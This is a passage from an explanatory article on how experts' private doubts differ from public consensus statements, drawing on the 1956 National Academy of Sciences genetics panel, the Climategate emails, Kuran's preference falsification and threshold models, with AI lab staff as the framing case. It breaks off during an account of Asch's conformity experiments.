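# Private dissent and public consensus statements among AI researchers and lab staff

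## Belief, acceptance and endorsement: what a consensus statement reports

A consensus statement is a text that presents a position as shared by a group of experts. Governments, doctors and newspapers rely on such statements because few outsiders can weigh the evidence themselves, and much of the public argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) takes place through them. Some of the people behind a consensus statement may doubt it. Private dissent occurs when a member of the group disagrees with its public position but does not say so in public.

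From 1907 to 1912, the British physicist William Henry Bragg argued in journals that X-rays and gamma rays were streams of particles, each a positive and a negative charge bound together. In 1908 he wrote to *Nature* of "the experimental proof of the material nature" of gamma rays. But in 1910 he privately told a German colleague, Arnold Sommerfeld, that he did not wish to press the theory unduly and thought it "the best model to be devised at present". Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, conclude from the letter that Bragg did not believe his own theory. A milder reading is that he had modest confidence in it and used it because he had nothing better. He also hedged his claims in print. He could even have changed his mind between 1908 and 1910, although he went on defending the theory in print after he wrote to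 Sommerfeld.

Bragg spoke only for himself. When a group writes a text, what each contributor thinks can also differ from what they all agree to print. In September 1999, climate scientists drafting part of the 2001 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, had to choose a diagram of past temperatures for the policy makers' summary. Chris Folland and Keith Briffa disagreed about it in emails that hackers released ten years later (Folland and Briffa, 2009). Folland worried that Briffa's tree-ring curve "dilutes the message rather significantly". Briffa answered that he did not mind what went into the summary if there was a general consensus. In the same email he wrote that he believed recent warmth "was probably matched about 1000 years ago", and he mentioned pressure to present a tidy story.

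The exchange is weak evidence of concealment. Michael Mann, who had produced one of the competing curves, replied the same day that he would happily add Briffa's series to the figure, though he wanted an explanation beside it so that sceptics could not exploit the mismatch. Briffa pointed to an article in *Science* in which he had already shown several reconstructions together. Satter (2010), in *'Climategate' inquiry mostly vindicates scientists*, reported that a later review of the hacked emails under Sir Muir Russell found no evidence of dishonesty or corruption. The review did fault the scientists and their university for a lack of openness, according to The Independent's *'Conspiracy theories finally laid to rest' by report*. Briffa's email does, however, show a person who holds one view and is ready to consent to another, and the word "agreement" does not distinguish between holding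 a view and consenting to it.

### Four things that "agreement" can mean

To believe something is to take it to be true. On the standard philosophical view, which Soter sets out in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, beliefs form more or less automatically in response to evidence, people cannot choose them for their usefulness, and they do not change with the setting. It would be odd, for example, to believe on Tuesdays but not on Thursdays that Mercury is the closest planet to the Sun. Belief also comes in degrees. A panel member who is 95 per cent sure of a claim and another who is 55 per cent sure can both truthfully say they think it correct, and a one-line finding will not show the difference in their confidence.

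Acceptance is adopting a claim as a basis for speech or action in some setting, whether or not one believes it. In *An ambiguity in Egan's concept of belief* (1986), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen warned against using "belief" and "acceptance" interchangeably. Soter quotes his later definition of acceptance as a policy of "deeming, positing, or postulating" a claim as a premise in some or all contexts. Soter's example is a lawyer who thinks her client is guilty but accepts the client's innocence while she argues the case. She need not accept it at brunch with her friends. Acceptance is voluntary, and practical reasons can justify it, as when a hospital needs one recommended dose and its doctors would each have picked a slightly different one.

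Soter also proposes that acceptance works psychologically as a kind of gating, in which the person keeps the belief but stops it from influencing her reasoning and conduct in the usual way. If that is right, a scientist who goes along with a committee still has her doubts afterwards, and asking her privately could in principle reveal them. The support for this proposal comes from research on how people regulate their emotions, so applying it to committees is a guess, though a reasonable one.

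Joint acceptance is a group's agreement to let a position stand as the group's own, whether or not every member believes it. Gilbert (1987), in *Modelling collective belief*, proposed the idea against the "summative" view, on which a group believes something when most of its members do. On Gilbert's model, the members must have shown one another that they are willing to let the claim stand. Andersen (2017), who applies the model to scientific communities, points out that they can do this without any of them believing it. The agreement then binds them. A member may still say "personally, I doubt it", but if she flatly contradicts the group view, the others have standing to rebuke her and may even ostracise her. Gilbert also thought that a group view could inhibit members from pursuing their own doubts, in which case anyone who later asked them privately would find less dissent than they might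 otherwise have developed. Masking is when experts present a common position in a way that hides how far they disagree. Beatty (2006), in *Masking Disagreement among Experts*, examined this practice in a 1956 American panel on radiation doses.

A person publicly endorses a position when she openly supports it herself, by signing it, putting her name to it as an author, or defending it before an audience. Public endorsement is the only one of the attitudes and acts covered by the word "agreement" that an outsider can observe person by person.

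An invented case illustrates how much belief, acceptance and endorsement can differ. A city asks five engineers how long an old bridge can keep carrying lorries, and their report gives ten years. All five have told the chair that the figure can stand as the panel's finding, but only the chair signs the report.

Ana, the chair, agrees with the panel's estimate that the bridge has ten years left, uses it in her other work and defends it at the press conference. Ben thinks seven is more accurate, but he uses ten in his own budget plans because the city needs a single number. He makes no public comment. Carla believes the panel's estimate but plans on five years because her employer halves every estimate for safety. She also makes no public comment. David believes and plans on seven, but he tells a newspaper that he is convinced of ten. Eva also doubts the estimate, ignores it in her own work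 and says nothing about it to anyone outside the panel.

The report is accurate as a record of joint acceptance, because all five members accept the figure when they act as the panel. In their own work, only Ana and Ben accept it. Only Ana and Carla believe the finding, while Ana and David have endorsed it in person. Ben, David and Eva are private dissenters, so the panel issued a unanimous report although most of its members doubt the finding. If David made his remark to the newspaper out of fear of his colleagues, it was preference falsification, the economist Timur Kuran's term for stating, under social pressure, an opinion one does not hold. If each doubter thought the other four believed the finding, the panel was in what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. A panel can also share a belief without reporting it. If all five members think the railings are too low but nobody raises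 it, the panel makes no finding about them.

### Four kinds of consensus statement

A government, an academy or an international body sets the question for a committee report, appoints the members and sets the terms. Members or staff write drafts, the members negotiate the wording, outside reviewers often comment, and the text appears in the committee's name. Joining commits a member to letting that text stand as the committee's finding, which requires only joint acceptance. Some bodies allow members who disagree with the majority to publish a minority report.

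Guidelines are recommendations for practice, most familiar from medicine. A professional society or health agency convenes a panel, which reviews the studies and settles each recommendation by discussion or vote. When the panel votes, a recommendation can pass despite objections from several members, and the published version may not give the count. A panel member commits to the recommendation as a rule for the profession. This is close to acceptance in Cohen's sense, since a doctor can follow a rule in the clinic while thinking the evidence for it is weak.

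With a multi-author paper, a few researchers usually write the draft and the others comment on it. Journals commonly require every author to approve the final version, so each name is an individual endorsement, and readers tend to take it as a sign of belief. Dang and Bright argue that readers should not do so. They imagine a scientist, Zahra, who publishes a new hypothesis although the existing literature counts against it and she does not think she has proved it. Her paper is still useful to the field, because if scientists published only what they fully believed, they would give up on unlikely ideas too early. Dang and Bright limit this argument to claims that scientists address to other specialists. They exempt testimony to policy makers, such as IPCC reports, to which a different standard applies. A paper in a specialist journal that ministers and reporters treat as guidance falls between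 these two cases, and its authors and readers may apply different standards to the same sentence.

An open letter requires the least of its signatories. A few organisers write a short text, and others can sign or decline but can seldom change the wording. Signers endorse the text as written and don't have to do any work on the question. The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman gives an extreme case. In 2009, before the earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy, an official falsely told residents that visiting experts had found a large shock less likely, and the experts did not correct him. Prosecutors later charged the experts over the false reassurance. About 5,000 scientists signed a protest letter that treated the charge as one of failing to predict an earthquake. Sandman (2017), in *Expert Disagreement*, concludes that apparently none of them had looked up the charge. He infers this from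 the mistake in the letter, but a signatory could have known the charge and signed anyway.

### What private dissent is not

Lying is the concept closest to private dissent from a public statement. On one common view, which Dang and Bright trace to the philosopher Kent Bach among others, a sincere assertion requires believing what one asserts. David breaks that rule when he talks to the newspaper, but Eva does not, because she has asserted nothing in her own name. So a private dissenter may or may not be lying, depending largely on whether the form of the statement makes each member a speaker. Whether a signatory must believe the statement is also disputed. Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher in that debate, holds that a person can properly assert what it is reasonable to believe even when she cannot bring herself to believe it. This would cover a signatory who defers to better-informed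 colleagues against her own hunch.

Other states look like private dissent from outside and involve no hidden disagreement at all. The examples in the table all concern the bridge.

| State | How it differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Private dissent | The person disagrees and keeps it out of public view | Eva thinks seven years and lets "ten" stand |
| Lying | The person asserts what she or he believes to be false | David tells a newspaper that he is convinced of ten |
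| Indifference | The person does not care which answer goes in | A member who came for the chapter on drainage waves the figure through |
| No opinion | The person has not formed a view | A traffic lawyer joins the panel and never assesses the steel |
| Duty of confidentiality | The silence has a separate cause and tells nothing about the opinion | A member who agrees with the finding declines to discuss the meetings |
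| Later change of mind | The person believed the statement when she made it | A member backs ten years in May, sees new corrosion data in July and now thinks six |

Telling these cases apart takes evidence, usually dated evidence. Briffa's remark that he did not mind what went into the summary could be mistaken for indifference if the rest of his email had not survived. A member bound by confidentiality may also disagree. She is then a private dissenter with an innocent reason for her silence, and outsiders cannot tell her from a colleague who agrees. Distinguishing hidden doubt from a change of mind requires knowing what the person thought at the time of publication, which a doubt first voiced years later does not establish.

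Having no independent opinion is probably more common than the table suggests. Sandman observes that most expert opinion is second-hand. For example, a paediatrician who says that vaccines are safe has typically not read the key studies, but knows what the specialists have concluded. She believes what she says, so she is not a dissenter, but adding her name to theirs provides little extra evidence.

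### Which way a hidden opinion can point

People who privately doubt a public statement may think the danger is greater than it implies, or smaller. Briffa seems to have leaned towards smaller, since his email said he thought recent warmth was less exceptional than the tidy story implied. Sandman describes a case that leans the other way. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, many American hospitals and medical schools told staff who had volunteered in West Africa to stay away from work for 21 days after their return. When the governor of New Jersey imposed a quarantine on returning volunteers, the public health profession almost unanimously condemned such measures as scientifically indefensible, and by Sandman's account none of those institutions publicly dissented. Their own policies were more cautious than their profession's public position. It is harder to know whether they believed the volunteers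 were dangerous. They said they were protecting patients, but a hospital may also keep staff at home because patients are nervous.

People can also agree about a danger and disagree about the remedy. In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency and an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, fought over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. Their risk estimates differed by a factor of ten or perhaps a hundred. Sandman asked a spokesperson on each side whether the organisation would change course if the other side's figure proved correct, and both said no. He first described these conversations in a 2001 column, from memory, about twelve years after the dispute. His account is weak evidence about the two organisations, but the distinction he draws does not depend on it. How dangerous something is, how much danger is tolerable, and what anyone should do about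 it are separate questions, and expertise on the first does not make someone an expert on the second. Someone who signs a call for a ban may privately agree with its estimate of the risk but think the ban is a mistake.

Many of the people best placed to judge AI work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Lab staff and academics sign open letters about AI's risks. Some letters only state a danger, while others demand a particular policy. Lab staff and academics also write papers together and sit on expert panels that report to governments. The labs publish safety policies and risk assessments under the company's name, and their executives write essays and testify to legislators. Most of a lab's staff neither sign its policies nor vote on them, so these policies are not consensus statements, though outsiders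 may read them as the staff's shared view. An engineer at a lab might privately think the danger is greater than her employer admits, or smaller than a letter she signed suggests. She might also fully accept the letter's warning but reject the pause it calls for.

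## Joint acceptance: why committees speak with one voice

In the mid-1950s the United States was testing atomic weapons in the open air, and radioactive dust was settling on people far away. The US National Academy of Sciences convened six panels to study the biological dangers. The genetics panel had to judge how much harm radiation would do to later generations and recommend a limit on the public's exposure. Its members included Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations. Warren Weaver, the chairman, was a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded some of the members' research.

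Beatty studied this panel in *Masking Disagreement among Experts*. He found that its members had to trade off the benefits of consensus against those of reporting their disagreements accurately, and that concerns about credibility and authority influenced how they did so.

### What the geneticists agreed and disagreed about

The members agreed that any dose of radiation, however small, can cause mutations, that nearly all detectable mutations are harmful, and that the damage rises in proportion to the total dose. This view is called the linear no-threshold model. Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist and the panel's most persistent critic, later read the transcripts of its meetings and found no member who challenged the model.

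The members disagreed about how to measure the harm. One of them, James Crow, recalled the dispute in 1987, and *Of Epistemes and Insects* retells his account. Muller wanted to count every mutation, because a harmful gene persists until early deaths or childlessness remove it from the population. Many of his colleagues thought it misleading to equate human welfare with success in leaving descendants. As a compromise, the report used Muller's reasoning alongside other approaches.

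The geneticists had more trouble agreeing on numbers. Weaver asked each of them, working alone, to estimate the genetic damage from a given dose to the whole population. By Calabrese's account, Weaver hoped that the answers would converge and so give the public more confidence in the panel. Of the twelve geneticists asked, Tracy Sonneborn, Clarence Little and James Neel declined because they thought too little was known. Neel wrote to Weaver that supplying figures would violate his obligation to society as a scientist. The other nine sent estimates, but their figures and methods often differed radically. Crow, who compiled the answers, warned Weaver on 29 March 1956 that the limits were so wide that readers would "not have any confidence in them at all".

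### What the panel printed

*Science* published most of the panel's summary report on 29 June 1956. The panel wrote that six geneticists had estimated how many new mutations would appear in the next generation if every American received ten roentgens (a unit of X-ray exposure) to the reproductive organs. Four had best estimates very close to five million, and the other two differed by a factor of two. Each thought the true number could be about ten times lower or higher than his best estimate, which gives a range of roughly 500,000 to 50 million.

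Readers learned that the estimate was rough. The panel called the result "disappointingly vague" and also told them that some geneticists did not find this kind of calculation meaningful. It did not tell them that three members had refused to make the calculation or, if Calabrese's count is right, that three more had made it but their answers were missing. A reader who hears that six experts nearly agree will be more reassured than one who knows that another six refused or gave answers that never appeared.

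The panel concealed a wider range for visible birth defects. It reported estimates of the "doubling dose", the amount of radiation that would double the natural mutation rate, from 5 to 150 roentgens, with several recent ones between 30 and 80. It then wrote that a dose of ten roentgens would cause some 50,000 additional inherited defects among the next 100 million children. That figure holds only if the doubling dose is 40. By the same arithmetic, a doubling dose of 5 gives 400,000 defects and one of 150 gives about 13,000. A reporter looking for a number would have copied down 50,000, although a careful reader could have worked out the range.

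According to Dellsén's *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, Beatty found that the panel members deliberately withheld how far they differed over the uncertainty and the right way to calculate, for fear of undermining their authority. The text in *Science* only partly fits that description, because the panel admitted both kinds of difference in general terms and masked only their extent.

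The panel recommended that the average person receive no more than ten roentgens from man-made sources between conception and the age of 30. It did not derive this limit from its estimates of damage, and explained that it had used ten roentgens in the damage calculation because that dose appeared in its recommendations. On the linear model every dose does some harm, so there was no genetic basis for choosing ten in particular. Practical considerations probably mattered more. Americans were already receiving about three roentgens from medical X-rays over 30 years, so a limit of ten left room for medicine and some atomic power. The panel described ten as "reasonable (not harmless, mind you, but reasonable)" and wrote that a more representative group would have to weigh the arguments for allowing more radiation.

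Joint acceptance is easy to defend for a limit like this one. A country needs a single limit, and a geneticist who would have picked eight could accept ten without misleading anyone about the biology. Joint acceptance is harder to defend for the estimate of mutations, because that was a claim about the world and nobody needed it to be a single number.

### A text the panel had not approved

Most of the public never saw the article in *Science* and learned of the panel's work through a "Report to the Public", which the Academy released on 12 June 1956 and sent to public libraries. The report made the front page of the *New York Times*. Calabrese and Giordano (2022), in *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences BEAR I*, published private letters about the report that four panel members wrote in February 1960. According to the letters, a writer from *Scientific American* had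 produced the genetics section, Weaver had approved it in a hurry, and the other members had not seen it before publication. The Academy wanted its report to come out on the same day as a British one.

Muller complained about a sentence that described human mutations with observable effects as "universally harmful". He called this an "unpardonable overstatement" and said he would not stay on a committee that might publish reports under his name before he had time to approve them. In *Science* the panel had written "practically all", and had explained that some genes behind normal human variation harm some people and benefit others.

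The four letters are good evidence of how the public text came to be, even though they were written within four days of one another and more than three years after the event. Two of the writers, William Russell and Alexander Hollaender, worked at the same laboratory and had discussed the matter. None of the passages that Calabrese and Giordano quote rejects the linear model, so the letters do not show hidden opposition to it. Russell did publish evidence in 1958 that mouse cells can repair some radiation damage when the dose arrives slowly, but by the same account he had changed his mind, having firmly believed the opposite before.

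Members who had not seen the text could not have jointly accepted it, so the Academy attributed to the panel a position it had never adopted. The members failed to correct this misattribution in public. Calabrese and Giordano suspect that money kept them quiet, because Weaver had told the panel he would press the Rockefeller Foundation for substantial new funding for genetics if they ended with "a really good case for it". They concede that this is speculation. Reluctance to embarrass a chairman who had acted under pressure would explain the silence just as well.

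### The charge of misconduct

In *Cancer risk assessment foundation unraveling* (2015), Calabrese accused the panel of falsifying the research record to promote the linear model. His best evidence is that nine geneticists sent estimates but the panel mentioned only six in print. If someone dropped three estimates because they spoiled the agreement, the panel misled its readers about a matter of fact, and Crow's letter supplies a motive. The omission could also have an innocent explanation. The members used different methods, and whoever compiled the figures may have thought that three of them could not be compared with the rest, though the panel should then have said so.

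The charge is weaker as an explanation of why the panel backed the linear model. Calabrese himself found that the members already took the model for granted, so they had no need to doctor estimates to persuade one another. The printed range of 500,000 to 50 million also showed that the estimate was very uncertain. Jan Beyea disputed the charge in the journal *Environmental Research* in 2016, arguing that later Academy panels had formed their own views of the linear model from data on mice and people and had not been duped by the 1956 report.

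One of the critics who asked *Science* in 2015 to retract the article quoted letters from 1957, which he attributed to panel members. In one passage, the writer admitted to having "a hard time keeping a straight face" at talk of the tremendous dangers of radiation. Another passage described a willingness to "stretch a point" for the sake of genetics research. These remarks are the closest the case comes to an admission that some geneticists privately thought the danger smaller than the public had come to believe. But they were written a year after the report and may have been aimed at the public scare rather than at the report itself.

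Calabrese has a stake in the dispute. He has long worked on an alternative to the linear model, and he disclosed in his 2015 paper that the US Air Force and the ExxonMobil Foundation had funded his research on dose and response for several years, though not that manuscript. This is a reason to check his inferences closely, but it does not affect the letters, which other historians can read.

### Two arguments for masking

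Beatty considers two reasons why experts might mask their disagreements. *Masking Expert Disagreement*, a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes both of them. Beatty calls one of them paternalistic: it is supposedly good for the public to hear one voice, as it is supposedly good for children when their parents settle their differences out of earshot. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

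1. The public needs advice that it can act on.
2. News that the advisers disagree makes their advice harder to act on.
3. The advisers can settle their differences better than the public can.
4. So the advisers should announce one position and keep their differences to themselves.

The public does need usable advice, but how much of a report has to provide it varies, as the ten-roentgen limit and the estimate of mutations show. Whether news of disagreement makes advice less usable is an empirical question, and the 1956 panel argued in its own report that it does not. The panel compared its rough estimates to a surgeon's estimate that a patient's chances are about nine in ten. It wrote that the patient finds this answer helpful and would have good reason to distrust a surgeon who claimed high precision.

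The claim that experts are best placed to settle their differences is plausible when they differ about genetics, but it fails when they differ about how much genetic harm a country should tolerate in return for cheaper power or stronger defences. The panel recognised this when it left that judgement to others. The comparison with parents doesn't support the claim either, since parents have authority over their children and an expert panel has none over the citizens it advises.

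Even if all the premises were true, it would not follow that a panel must hide its members' disagreements to speak with one voice. A panel can jointly accept a recommendation of ten roentgens and add that its members' estimates of the damage differ widely, or it can print a minority report. The public then has one piece of advice to act on and can also see how well supported it is.

Beatty's other argument concerns the experts' standing:

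1. The public is better off if it trusts experts on technical questions.
2. When experts contradict one another in public, people begin to doubt that they know enough to be worth trusting.
3. Experts with a good record on similar questions can point to it, but some have no such record.
4. So experts without a good record should play down their disagreements.

This is much closer to what Crow feared. His letter is evidence that a panel member believed visible disagreement destroys confidence, though it cannot show that he was right. Some loss of confidence would have been justified, because trust in experts benefits the public only when it roughly matches what the experts know. Someone who learns that experts cannot agree how to calculate an estimate understands it better and has good reason to trust it less.

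Dellsén disputes the idea that visible disagreement should lower trust in the claims on which experts do agree. Let J mean that the evidence justifies the agreed claim, C that the experts agree on it, and D that they disagree about other claims in the same field. Learning of D should raise a listener's confidence in J, so that

P(J | C and D) > P(J | C),

exactly when

P(D | C and J) > P(D | C and not J).

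Experts' disagreement about other questions supports a claim they agree on if such disagreement is more likely when the agreed claim is justified than when it is not. Dellsén thinks this is usually so. A group that settles on unjustified claims probably agrees too easily, and will tend to agree about everything else too. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 80 per cent of the claims on which a field agrees are justified, and that experts disagree about neighbouring questions 60 per cent of the time when the agreed claim is justified and 30 per cent of the time when it is not. A listener who hears them disagreeing should then raise his confidence in the agreed claim from 80 to about 89 per cent.

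By Dellsén's argument, the public would have had reason to trust the 1956 panel's linear model more if it had known how fiercely the geneticists disagreed about the numbers. But if Calabrese is right that the panel never debated the model, the members may have agreed on it because they had all learned it in the same laboratories, while feeling free to argue about everything else. They would then have been about as likely to quarrel whether or not the model was justified, so a listener could learn little about it from their quarrels. Dellsén's argument also gives no reason to trust the panel's estimate of mutations, since the members disputed it. And he describes what a rational listener should conclude, which may not be what newspaper readers do conclude.

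Hanson asks whether the public may infer that experts who hide their disagreements have an unappealing track record, or know less than they pretend. That inference doesn't always hold. In 1956, for example, the study of radiation's effects on human heredity was too young to have much of a record. But once people suspect that panels hide disagreement, they have reason to wonder about every unanimous report, including those whose authors really agree.

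Both arguments also depend on the masking staying hidden. The objection is that exposure loses more trust than candour would have. If p is the chance of exposure, E the trust lost on exposure and C the trust lost by being candid at the start, masking protects trust on average only when p × E is smaller than C. If exposure does five times the damage of candour, for example, masking loses more trust on average than candour once the chance of exposure passes one in five. That chance is considerable for a panel that keeps transcripts and whose members leave their letters to libraries.

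The aftermath of the 1956 report gives the objection some support. The National Association of Scholars, an American group of academics, published *A Letter to the National Academy of Sciences*, which called on the Academy to admit to subterfuge and retract the report. *More fraudulent history of cancer risk assessment* (2025) renewed the accusation of falsified data almost seventy years after the report was published. However, much of the campaign comes from people who oppose the linear model on scientific or economic grounds and would have attacked a candid report as well. Nobody has measured how much trust the Academy lost. The delay also matters, because the panel kept its authority for decades and its successors had to answer the accusations. Masking can therefore be a reasonable risk for a panel's members even when it is a bad one for the institution, which will outlive them.

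### What co-authors leave out of a paper

Scientific papers also present a single view, although no government requires them to. In *The hidden research paper* (2002), Richard Horton, then editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, tested whether that view represents the contributors' own views. He picked ten research articles from his journal and asked the 54 named contributors six questions about the meaning of their study. Thirty-six (67 per cent) replied, and he compared their answers with one another and with the published text.

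When asked directly, contributors often admitted important weaknesses they had left out of the article. They also frequently disagreed about how important their findings were, what the findings implied, and what research should come next. Little of this appeared in the articles.

Ten articles hand-picked by an editor cannot show how common the problem is, and a third of the contributors did not reply. Asking about weaknesses also invites people to name some, including ones they think too minor to print. Horton subtitled his Peer Review Congress presentation of the work "Evidence of Suppressed Opinion, Censored Criticism, and Serious Bias Among Contributors", which is stronger than his evidence. A senior author may have struck out a missing doubt, but it may also have been cut to meet a word limit or never raised with the other contributors. The study does show that asking co-authors separately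 can bring out reservations that their joint text does not contain. That supports the suggestion in Soter's account of acceptance that people who go along with a group position keep their doubts.

### Whether co-authors must believe their conclusion

Dang and Bright would see no problem with a contributor who doubted the main finding. Philosophers have proposed three standards for assertions: the claim should be true, and the speaker should have justification for it and believe it. Dang and Bright argue that the main result of a scientific paper may fail all three and still deserve publication. Science works as a division of labour, in which some people develop ideas that others will test and perhaps refute.

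The case seems even stronger for papers with many authors. In a clinical trial, the statistician may be cautious about an effect that excites the surgeon, and neither can choose to believe what the other does. If every contributor had to believe the conclusion, the most sceptical one would have a veto, and teams would have an incentive to leave sceptics out. If co-authors can jointly accept a conclusion without all believing it, the sceptic can stay on the team and improve the work.

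The most serious objection is that the argument covers only what scientists tell other specialists, and the boundary between specialists and everyone else hardly exists in practice. Dang and Bright's own essay for Nautilus, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, begins with scientists drawing on hundreds of studies of masks to decide on policy. A doctor may likewise read *The Lancet* to treat patients rather than to refute it. *Scientific Method and Scientific Madness*, a commentary on their argument, points out that readers ordinarily expect a scientific statement to be true, justified or at least earnestly believed by the person who makes it. If authors follow a different rule, readers will give their statements too much weight.

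Dang and Bright could answer that readers should change their expectations, which is reasonable for specialists. A specialist can judge a result from the methods and data without knowing what its authors believe. But she can do so only if the authors report the flaws they know of in the study, and Horton's contributors often had not. Their omissions are therefore harder to excuse than a lack of belief would have been. The defence does not apply to the 1956 panel, because the panel was advising the government and the public, who could not check its estimates themselves.

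## Preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance: how silence sustains itself

A co-author who leaves a doubt out of a joint paper may simply have agreed to the common text, and she may admit the doubt to anyone who asks. Self-censorship, by contrast, means withholding an opinion because one expects to suffer for voicing it. A panel member censors herself if, for fear of the consequences, she says nothing while her colleagues praise a finding she doubts. If she joins in the praise to stay on good terms with them, she goes further and falsifies her preference.

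Kuran introduced the term "preference falsification" in 1987 and developed the idea in his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definition of a private preference as what someone "would express in the absence of social pressures". In principle, a researcher can therefore test for preference falsification by removing the pressure and seeing whether the answer changes.

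### The cost of speaking and the cost of silence

In Kuran's account, a person deciding what opinion to voice weighs three payoffs: what the group ends up deciding (intrinsic utility), how others treat her for voicing it (reputational utility), and being true to herself (expressive utility). In a large population, one more voice hardly affects the decision, so her choice depends on the other two. On a panel of twelve, a single doubter might change the outcome, which gives her a reason to speak that a voter in a national election lacks.

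The reputational payoff includes jobs, grants, invitations and friendships. Golman, who has modelled the pressure to voice popular opinions, suggests that listeners reward or punish an opinion because they treat it as a sign of the speaker's values. A toxicologist who disagrees with her colleagues about how dangerous a chemical is could therefore decide to keep quiet. If she thinks it is less dangerous than they do, she may sound as if she cares less about the people exposed to it, and if she thinks it is more dangerous, she may sound like a scaremonger.

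But people also lose something by keeping quiet. *Quick Take*, a Substack post on Kuran's work, quotes his argument that people get satisfaction from expressing their preferences and so "incur an opportunity cost from concealing them". He also uses this argument to explain why some people oppose a popular policy even when they know that they are powerless and that powerful groups will think worse of them.

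A person voices her opinion if concealing it would harm her at least as much as voicing it would harm her reputation, and otherwise she conceals it. The harm to her reputation usually falls as other people speak up, because each new speaker stands out less and has fewer colleagues left to disapprove of her. So each person becomes willing to speak once a certain number of others have.

### Ten researchers with the same doubt

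In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person joins in, and gave the decision to join a riot as an example. Kuran later used similar reasoning to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone.

Suppose ten researchers all doubt a finding that their institute has endorsed. A researcher who voices the doubt loses 10 points of reputation if nobody else has spoken, and one point less for each colleague who has, so R = 10 − k after k colleagues have spoken. The researchers are equally sure that the finding is wrong, but they differ in how much silence bothers them. E is 10 for the boldest, 9 for the next, and so on down to 1 for the most cautious. Their thresholds are therefore 0, 1, 2 and so on to 9.

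The boldest researcher speaks without waiting for anyone. That lowers the penalty for speaking to 9, which the second researcher will accept. Her speaking lowers it to 8, the third joins, and so on until all ten have spoken.

Now suppose silence bothers the second researcher slightly less, so that her E is 8 and her threshold is 2. The boldest researcher speaks and the penalty for speaking falls to 9, but nobody else has an E that high. The other nine stay silent, although they doubt the finding exactly as much as before.

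Let F(n) be the number of people whose threshold is n or lower. People stop joining at the first n for which F(n) = n. With the original thresholds, F(0) is 1, F(1) is 2 and so on, so each new speaker prompts another until all ten have spoken. After the change, F(1) is 1, so only one person speaks. Granovetter concluded that counting preferences is not enough to determine what a group will do.

A chance event can end the silence. If the most cautious researcher retires and publishes her doubt, two people have spoken and the penalty for speaking falls to 8. The two researchers with a threshold of 2 then speak, and four speakers are enough for the next two to join. Soon all ten have spoken. An outsider might think new evidence had changed their minds, when only the penalty for speaking had changed. Sudden outspokenness, such as the public warnings by AI lab staff in September 2026, therefore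 does not by itself show that opinion has shifted.

When many people voice the same doubt, they may not all have held it for long. Once most of an institute has turned against a finding, someone who still believes it may join the critics to avoid looking foolish. Public opinion can therefore overstate private doubt after a period of understating it.

Small changes in a real group probably matter less than they do among the ten researchers. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited Granovetter's model and found that a little randomness in what individuals do can make the outcome less sensitive to such changes. If each of the nine silent researchers has a 5 per cent chance each month of speaking out regardless, perhaps in anger, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 per cent, in the first month and more than 99 per cent within a year. Any one of them is enough to prompt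 the rest to speak. A silence that lasts for years would need a wider gap between thresholds, or people who punish the first to speak.

The model is also too easy to fit to events. Nobody can observe a threshold directly, so after any surge of dissent anyone can invent a set of thresholds that would have produced it. Only an earlier record, such as an anonymous survey, could show that people had the doubt before they voiced it.

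### Doubters, followers and people who misjudge one another

Kuran's theory concerns people who know what they think and hide it. In pluralistic ignorance, the doubters also misjudge one another's views. This can happen without anyone lying, because each member takes the others' silence for agreement while knowing that her own silence does not mean she agrees.

In an information cascade, people follow earlier speakers and set aside their own evidence. Rasmusen (1998), reviewing Kuran's book, mentions a group in a Korean restaurant that lets one person choose the dishes. The others defer to him because they think he knows the food, not because they are afraid of him.

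Experts can defer in the same way. Suppose several reviewers each test a drug and announce their conclusions in turn. Each test is right two times in three, and beforehand the drug was as likely to be safe as unsafe. The first two reviewers announce "safe". The third reviewer's test found the drug unsafe, but she can infer that the first two tests found it safe (assuming the second reviewer would have trusted her own test if it had disagreed with the first). With two results against one, the odds are 2 to 1 that the drug is safe, so she sincerely says "safe". Her announcement reveals nothing about her own test, so the fourth reviewer faces the same choice, as does everyone after her. If the drug is in fact unsafe, there is a one in nine chance that the first two tests are both wrong, in which case every later reviewer will sincerely give the wrong answer too.

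| State | Her own view of the claim | What she thinks the others believe | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference falsification | She doubts it but says she agrees | It varies; she may know that they doubt it too | Her answer changes when nobody can trace it to her |
| Pluralistic ignorance | She doubts it, as most members do | She wrongly thinks that most of them believe it | Members' private answers differ from their guesses about one another |
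| Information cascade | She believes it, although her own evidence points the other way | She thinks they have good evidence for it | Her private and public answers match, but a judgement she recorded before hearing the others differs |

Preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance often occur together, since people who pretend to agree mislead one another, but they can also occur separately. Employees who praise a director's hopeless plan may all know that their colleagues are pretending. Publishing an anonymous count of their opinions would do little to get them to speak up, because they fear the director. The same count could end the silence in a group whose members each thought they were alone in disagreeing.

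A follower in a cascade actually agrees with the consensus, just as a paediatrician who relies on vaccine specialists agrees with them. An anonymous survey would correctly record the follower as agreeing, not as a private dissenter.

### Conformity in the laboratory and on campus

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked groups of seven to nine American college students to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. Only one student in each group was a real participant. Asch had told the others to give the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. In those rounds his 123 participants went along with the wrong answer 36.8 per cent of the time, while students who judged the lines alone made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. About a quarter of the participants never went along.

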